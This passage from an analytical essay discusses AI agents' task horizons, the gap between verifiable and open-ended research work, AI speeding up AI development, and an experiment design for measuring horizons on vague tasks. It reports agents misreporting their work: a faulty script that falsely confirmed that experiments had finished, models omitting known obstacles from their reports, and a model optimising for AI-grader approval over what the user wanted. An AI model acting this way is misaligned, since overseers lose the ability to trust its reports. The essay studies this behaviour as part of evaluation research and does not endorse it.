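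Even a large gap could close quickly. If task horizons double every 3.6 months, a 100-fold gap would take about two years to close and a 33-fold gap about a year and a half. These estimates assume that performance on real work improves as fast as performance on the benchmark, which Naam disputes. They also assume that research judgment improves along the same curve as programming. Judgment could instead improve in jumps, or hardly at all while horizons keep doubling.

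This could matter less if agents speed up the research that produces better agents. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* reports METR's best guess that AI accounts for about 80% of Anthropic's recent speedup. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR also saw no evidence of significant bottlenecks ahead. But Naam cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano in which increased spending and other inputs appear to explain much of the speedup.

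Such a loop can rely on human judgment for some time. OpenAI's researchers mostly credited people with the key ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, although one specialist in pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) said an agent had suggested important ones. Staff also thought they were still better than the models at picking promising directions. Another pretraining specialist agreed but wasn't at all sure this would last long.

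As long as people choose the research directions, faster research could lengthen agents' task horizons on work that can be checked without showing that agents can choose directions themselves. Whether faster research also improves agents' judgment depends partly on whether researchers can measure judgment well enough to train it.

### Four explanations

People explain the gap between clear and vague work in several ways, and each explanation makes a different prediction.

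| Explanation | What should happen if it is right |
|---|---|
| Training mostly rewards results that a program can check | Agents do worse wherever checking is hard, in any scaffold |
| Agents misjudge their own work | Accurate outside criticism fixes most of the failures |
| Agents lack background or lose it during a run | Agents improve a lot with an employee's knowledge and a better memory |
| Scaffolds are weak | The same model does much better in a different scaffold |

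The training explanation fits METR's results best. Reinforcement learning is hard to apply when success is ill-defined or slow to confirm, as it is when someone picks a new research direction. The explanation also fits one commentator's impression of one model. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, the blogger Zvi finds that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems and is very good at producing what an AI grader would rate highly, but struggles to work out what the user wanted. OpenAI's 25% figure on code for running models fits the explanation less well, since a program can check much of that work.

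Misjudgment clearly causes some failures, such as the agent whose faulty script confirmed that every experiment had finished. But the agents in the shadow evaluations received accurate criticism and still didn't change their approach. Agents can also know about a problem and leave it out of their reports, which better self-assessment wouldn't fix. Zvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* says that in OpenAI's tests, the GPT-6.2 models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to omit known obstacles when reporting their work.

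Missing context probably explains much of the gap on employees' tasks. METR's own tasks are self-contained, while a researcher's request may depend on a conversation from last month. A laboratory could test this explanation by giving the same requests to agents and to skilled new hires. If the new hires did just as badly, the requests would be the problem. Memory during a run also matters, as the ARC-AGI-3 scores showed, but extra restarts seemed to make little difference in the shadow evaluations.

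Scaffolds are the least convincing explanation for failures in open-ended research, because changing the scaffold in the shadow evaluations made little difference, but they may still contribute to the gap. METR chooses a scaffold for each model and adjusts it on a small set of practice tasks before measuring a horizon, and Marcus attributes much of the recent progress to tools and harnesses. Developers have had far more practice building such tools for programming than for deciding what to study.

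### What a horizon for vague tasks would require

The most useful experiment would keep the underlying work the same and vary how much the instructions specify. One version of a task would include the goal and the pass mark, another only a question, and a third only a general direction. METR could then fit a separate curve to each version. If the 50% point fell from 40 hours to two as the instructions got vaguer, the difference would measure how much vagueness reduces the length of tasks the agent can complete half the time.

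To measure time horizons on vague tasks, METR would have to give people the same vague instructions as the agents and time them from when they received them, including the days spent on ideas that failed. Its current method uses only people's successful attempts. ErnestScribbler found that counting people's failed attempts as well raises the horizons by 28% to 47%, and the effect would probably be larger on vague tasks, where more people would fail.

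Graders would need to agree on a standard in advance and judge human and AI answers without knowing which was which. They would also have to accept good answers to a question they hadn't expected, and credit an agent that correctly reported that the data couldn't settle the matter. Nobody should step in to help the agent partway through, or the experimenters should at least count each time someone does.

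This would be expensive. If three people each did 30 tasks of 40 hours, the 3,600 hours of work would cost $540,000 at the $150 an hour that METR assumed for the speedrun. Three versions of every task would triple the cost, because someone who has seen the detailed instructions can't start afresh from the vague ones. Grading would cost extra, and experts might disagree so much about the results that the curve would be too uncertain to use. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish.
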